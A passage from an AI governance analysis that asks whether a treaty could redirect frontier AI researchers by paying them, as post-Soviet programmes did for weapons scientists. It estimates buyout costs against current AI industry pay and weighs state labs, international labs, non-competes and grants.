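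The calculation would be different for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building general AI. If it paid former frontier researchers to develop medical AI, they would stay in practice, and some of their methods for training a better medical model might also make a general one cheaper to train. Paying them to do something unrelated would let their skills fade, but fewer would accept the offer.

Experts can also spread knowledge without emigrating, by training foreign students, which Parrish and Robinson call "brain drain through training." In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Grants to individual scientists do little to stop a university from selling courses. The same would be true in AI, where teachers don't have to be in the same country as their students.

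### Why Russia left

Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. A senior official at its atomic energy agency told American auditors in July 2007 that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. At 14 of the 22 institutes the auditors visited, staff said that salaries arrived regularly, other funding had increased, and there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern.

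The State Department had begun to end support for institutes that could pay their own staff. The Energy Department had no such plan and was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to manage without American help.

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the International Science and Technology Center, and officials later said it would be out by 2015. According to WMD Junction, Russia decided to leave because its security agencies feared that the Center helped foreigners spy and officials disliked the Center's tax-free status. Officials also considered its work in Russia finished, because most Soviet-era scientists had died or retired and the state was spending more on science.

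The future of about 342 projects was uncertain for nine months before Russia agreed to let those with approved funding finish. In 2015 the Center moved to Nazarbayev University in Astana, Kazakhstan. It still supports scientists in other countries, but it no longer has a role in Russia, where most of the Soviet weapons scientists worked.

### Hiring the experts instead

A government can also deny experts to a rival by employing them itself. One aim of Operation Paperclip, which brought German specialists to the United States after the Second World War, was to keep them away from the Soviet Union. President Truman barred anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, but officials rewrote some files to get people past the rule. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had been an SS officer. His team in Alabama built the Redstone, a missile that carried nuclear warheads, before it built the rockets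 that took astronauts to the Moon.

The Soviet Union did the same by force. In October 1946 its troops put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains to the east. Soviet officials kept many of them away from the most secret projects and sent most of them home in the 1950s, once Soviet engineers had learned what they could from them. Both countries wanted weapons work to continue, but on their own side.

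The United States tried recruitment again after 1991, on a small scale. In *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, Eisner argued for employing former Soviet military researchers who were already in the United States and looking for research jobs. He said they could have contributed to weapons programmes in countries such as Iraq, but also to the American economy.

The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of October 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields, without requiring the usual job offer. The law expired after four years, and Congress revived it in 2002 with a limit of 950. Even if all of the original 750 visas had gone to senior weapons scientists, only 1% to 2.5% of the estimated total number of such scientists would have received one.

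Recruitment has a more lasting effect than a grant, because someone who settles in another country is unlikely to return to their old laboratory when the money stops. It also benefits the country that pays for it. The economist Ina Ganguli found signs that Soviet émigrés helped spread ideas in the United States, especially in chemistry and the life sciences.

Recruiting researchers from another country does little to restrain a technology, because an AI researcher who leaves Beijing for San Francisco strengthens a different laboratory. China would also object much more strongly to losing its best AI researchers than Russia did to foreigners paying scientists who stayed in Russia.

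### When paying people can work

The post-Soviet programmes had unusual advantages. The scientists badly needed money, so $20 a day was a good offer. Few other employers wanted their most dangerous skills, and those that did were mostly governments under heavy suspicion, in countries where few Russians wanted to live. The scientists' own government also cooperated by certifying who had weapons experience, allowing foreigners to pay its scientists and letting auditors into many of its institutes.

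Frontier AI researchers today, by contrast, are very well paid, and many companies compete to hire them for legal work. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants its best researchers to stop. If the United States offered to pay Moonshot's engineers to do something harmless, the Chinese government would probably treat the offer as an attack on its industry.

A treaty that banned frontier research would change this. Companies would have to close their frontier projects, so many researchers would need new work, and few employers could legally hire them for their most dangerous skills. The countries in the treaty would also have a reason to help, since they would have agreed to the ban. Redirection is therefore much more promising as part of a treaty like MIRI's than as a replacement for one.

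Paying AI researchers to do other work would work best on those who would otherwise break the rules because they need the money. It would do less for researchers who want to build general AI out of curiosity, ambition or a belief that it will benefit humanity. Such motives are common in AI, and a civilian salary doesn't remove them. The salary might even make it easier to break the rules, since a researcher paid for 70 days of medical work a year would have plenty of time for a private project on ten H100s.

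Even in favourable conditions, 12% of the grant recipients in Ball and Gerber's survey said they would consider working in one of the four countries. A programme that leaves one in eight people open to an offer can still be useful when building the weapon takes a whole team, as it does with nuclear weapons. It would be far from enough if a few people with a handful of chips could build a dangerous AI system.

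## What it would cost to employ elite AI researchers at market pay

Russian weapons scientists accepted $20 a day because they had few better offers. A government that wanted to hire leading AI researchers today would have to bid against some of the richest companies in the world.

### What AI companies pay

The best figures come from mandatory company filings. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff pay in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That averages $106,920 a month per employee, or about $1.28 million a year, including employees in sales and administration.

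OpenAI's British subsidiary paid even more. In 2025 it spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, about £2.3 million each, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The average was £1.1 million a year earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. AI researchers received the most, so their average was probably higher.

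Shares make up most of this pay. The London staff received £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August. That is less than a third of the company's average total pay.

The largest sums are much less certain. In July 2025, Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to staff its new superintelligence laboratory. Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026) compares the companies' accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said they were real and cheap compared with the value such people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

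Meta's most famous offer, to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and an excellent share price, but he turned it down, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. He joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion, which seems to confuse the offer Tulloch refused with the pay he later accepted.

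A more recent rumour is that someone offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in shares over four years. The investor Jason Calacanis said so on a podcast, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026).

| Pay | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average of all staff, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million a year | Company prospectus |
| OpenAI in Britain, average of all staff, 2025 | £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) | Filed accounts |
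| Meta signing bonuses, 2025 | Up to $100 million | Rivals confirmed offers, but Meta denied paying such a bonus |
| Meta's first offer to Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | Press report; he declined |
| A new graduate | $40 million over four years | A remark on a podcast |

Chinese companies pay less at most levels. Ordinary researchers at large firms earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($300,000 to $450,000), according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Perhaps 10 to 20 people at each large company earn more than 10 million yuan, and a few can earn over 100 million (about $15 million). These figures come from headhunters and staff rather than company accounts.

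No ordinary civil-service pay scale comes close to these sums. A national laboratory or a government AI security institute would need a special scale to match them, and its new recruits might earn many times as much as their managers. Ministers would also have to defend the spending. The average package at OpenAI's London office was 58 times the median income of full-time workers in Britain.

### The bill for hiring everyone

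A government that hired a core group of 150 researchers, the upper end of Luan's guess, at $10 million a year each would pay $1.5 billion a year. Hiring the 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues counted, at $1.5 million each, would cost $7.5 billion a year. The third row of the table uses 50,000 people, in line with Scher's broader estimate of tens of thousands. All the pay levels are assumptions.

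| People | Assumed pay | Cost per year | Share of four cloud companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $10 million | $1.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | $1.5 million | $7.5 billion | 1.1% |
| 50,000 | $1 million | $50 billion | 7% |

The last column compares these costs with the four largest cloud companies' planned spending on data centres and AI chips in 2026, which Huxiu puts at more than $700 billion. At that rate, the companies would spend $1.5 billion in about 19 hours and $7.5 billion in about four days.

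The same sums far exceed what earlier redirection programmes spent. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had spent $309 million by early 2008, according to Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran* (2008). That is about $18,500 over 13 years for each of the 16,700 weapons scientists the department claimed to have reached. The scientists received only part of the money, because it also paid for equipment and for work at American laboratories. Hiring 5,000 AI researchers for one year would cost 24 times the $309 million.

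The middle estimate is probably too low for today's industry. Anthropic's payroll alone is running at $6.8 billion a year, and the prospectus figures imply that it has about 5,300 employees. A government with $7.5 billion could therefore pay for little more than a year of Anthropic's payroll, and it would still have to hire the researchers at OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies.

### How buying people out raises the price

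These sums are based on pay staying the same however many researchers the government hires, but companies would almost certainly offer more to those who were left. Huxiu argues that an AI company bases a star's pay partly on how much it would lose if a rival hired that person. The fewer such people are available, the more each one is worth to a company that already has the chips.

A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose there are *N* researchers, the government hires *h* of them, and the companies always spend the same total, *B*, on the rest. Each remaining researcher then earns *B*/(*N* − *h*). The government has to match that to stop its own researchers from going back, so its bill is *hB*/(*N* − *h*). With 150 researchers and $1.5 billion of company spending, the results are:

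| Researchers the government hires | Researchers left | Pay for each | Government's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | $20 million | $1.5 billion |
| 135 | 15 | $100 million | $13.5 billion |
| 149 | 1 | $1.5 billion | $223.5 billion |

Hiring half the researchers costs as much as the original calculation budgeted for all of them. The total cost rises steeply after that, and a policy meant to replace limits on chips would need to hire almost all of them.

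Companies might respond differently, for example by training substitutes or relying more on AI agents. That would hold pay down, but it would also mean that the government had bought out the wrong people. Companies might also spend more than the model assumes. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that has committed that much to computing power could justify paying billions to keep the staff who make it useful.

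A buyout would be much cheaper after a treaty banned frontier training, because the ban would end most of this bidding. The government would then have to match only what researchers could earn in other legal work or what a country outside the treaty might offer.

### Newcomers and payments that never end

Paying people because they have a dangerous skill also rewards others for learning it. Students already respond to high pay. 智能涌现 describes a graduate student in China who was earning 5,000 yuan a day as an intern and wanted to graduate that year because a manager had said a full-time job could pay 3 million yuan. Two years earlier, doctoral interns earned about 10,000 yuan a month.

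If the number of eligible people grew by 23% a year, as the number of NeurIPS conference papers did between 2019 and 2022, a buyout that began with 5,000 people would cover about 14,000 after five years. At $1.5 million per person per year, it would cost about $226 billion over its first ten years, compared with $75 billion if the group stayed the same size. A generous buyout might make the group grow even faster.

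The government could avoid this by paying only people who were already in the field on a certain date. That would remove the reward for joining later, but newcomers could still do the work that others had been paid to give up. The government would also have to check applicants' claims carefully. In the Energy Department's programme, more than half of the participants whose records auditors examined reported no weapons experience, and an AI programme could offer a dishonest applicant several hundred times as much money.

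Ending the payments would be difficult too. Members of Congress criticised the Energy Department's programme in 2008 for having no "exit strategy" even after Russia's economy had recovered. An AI buyout has no similar point at which the payments would stop being needed. Researchers could return to frontier work whenever the money stopped. Some would be badly out of practice by then, but that might not matter much if AI systems could do most of the work for them.

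### Shares, mission and chips

A fixed salary can't easily replace shares in a company that may grow several times larger. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, valuing the company at up to $1.4 trillion, and to begin trading on 19 November, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. Employees will also receive special shares that let them vote on certain limited company matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is something no government job provides.

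Shares can also turn out to be worth less than expected. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that some people had talked of a $2 trillion valuation only weeks earlier. Researchers who worry about a crash might accept a smaller but guaranteed salary. A government could also match the lost pay almost exactly by buying a listed company's shares and giving them to researchers who left it, but those researchers would then profit from the success of the work they had been paid to abandon.

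Some employees will soon be too rich for pay to matter much. Fore reports that about 400 current and former employees of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, held stakes worth over $100 million each after it listed its shares. Someone with that much money has little reason to take a job they don't want for $1.5 million a year, or even $10 million.

Many researchers also care about what they are building. In *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, a podcast episode from The Verge in early 2026, the reporter Hayden Field said that ideology and mission motivate them more than pay does. Meta's experience fits this. It hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that Huxiu cites, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. But Anthropic also pays extremely well, and its rising value gave people a financial reason to join, so these figures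 can't be used to separate the two motives.

Tulloch's case is just as hard to interpret. He left Meta in September 2026, about a year after joining, waiting only for the company to launch its Muse models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). His reasons are unclear, so the case shows only that one of the industry's best-paid employees was willing to leave.

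Anthropic seems unsure how much its staff care about money. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted being unhappy with the idea.

A sense of mission can also reduce what a government has to pay. 凤凰网科技 reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI companies were racing to build something they might be unable to control. Such researchers might do safety work for far less than the market rate. But they are among the least likely to build a dangerous system in secret. A voluntary buyout would tend to attract the researchers who worry most about AI and leave behind those most determined to build it.

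Access to chips creates a similar problem. A salary and a few machines would hardly satisfy researchers who want to test their ideas on a large cluster. The government could give them one, and 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million at 2025 prices, far less than the $1.5 billion in pay for the core group. But the government would then be funding the frontier research it had hired them to prevent.

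### Four ways to pay, and who would agree

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | The legislature and the researchers | Companies that lose staff, and rival governments |
| International laboratory | At least the United States and China, and the researchers | Security agencies in both countries |
| Long paid non-compete periods | Employers and staff, or a legislature that imposes them | Companies that want to hire, and many staff |
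| Grants for safety or applied work | The funder, the researchers and their institutions | Few people, because nobody has to stop anything |

A state laboratory is the simplest option to set up, since one government can do it alone. Researchers might join for the chips, the pay or out of patriotism. The laboratory could keep their skills from a rival, as Operation Paperclip did, but it would restrain AI only if the government refused to build dangerous systems itself. A rival government would have little reason to believe a promise not to build them, and might start a similar laboratory.

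An international laboratory could reassure the United States and China, because their researchers would see each other's work every day. A single employer would also stop the two governments from outbidding each other. Getting their consent would be very hard, because both would have to relax restrictions on the people they most want to protect. China now requires leading AI staff to get permission for foreign travel, and the United States briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models.

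Under a paid non-compete agreement, a researcher who leaves a company is paid to stay out of the field for an agreed time. If 750 of 5,000 staff left each year and each received $1.5 million for a year out of the field, the cost would be about $1.1 billion a year. Companies might pay some of this themselves to keep their methods from rivals. Even one year away would make a researcher's knowledge of the latest methods much less valuable to a rival.

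Non-compete agreements restrict only people who leave, so everyone who stays can continue frontier work. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, also refuses to enforce most non-competes. Some secrets would escape anyway. 智能涌现 reports that candidates sometimes describe their team's methods to a rival in job interviews.

Grants for safety or applied research would meet the least resistance, and they could support people who had already decided to leave frontier work. But the funder controls only the project it pays for. In 2008 two members of Congress accused the Energy Department of giving $3.4 million to two Russian institutes that were also helping Iran build a nuclear reactor at Bushehr. According to Physics Today, the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, replied that the department's projects did nothing for Iran's nuclear programme. Even if he was right, the grants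 had not stopped the institutes from working for Iran. An AI company could likewise accept money for medical research while its frontier team kept working.
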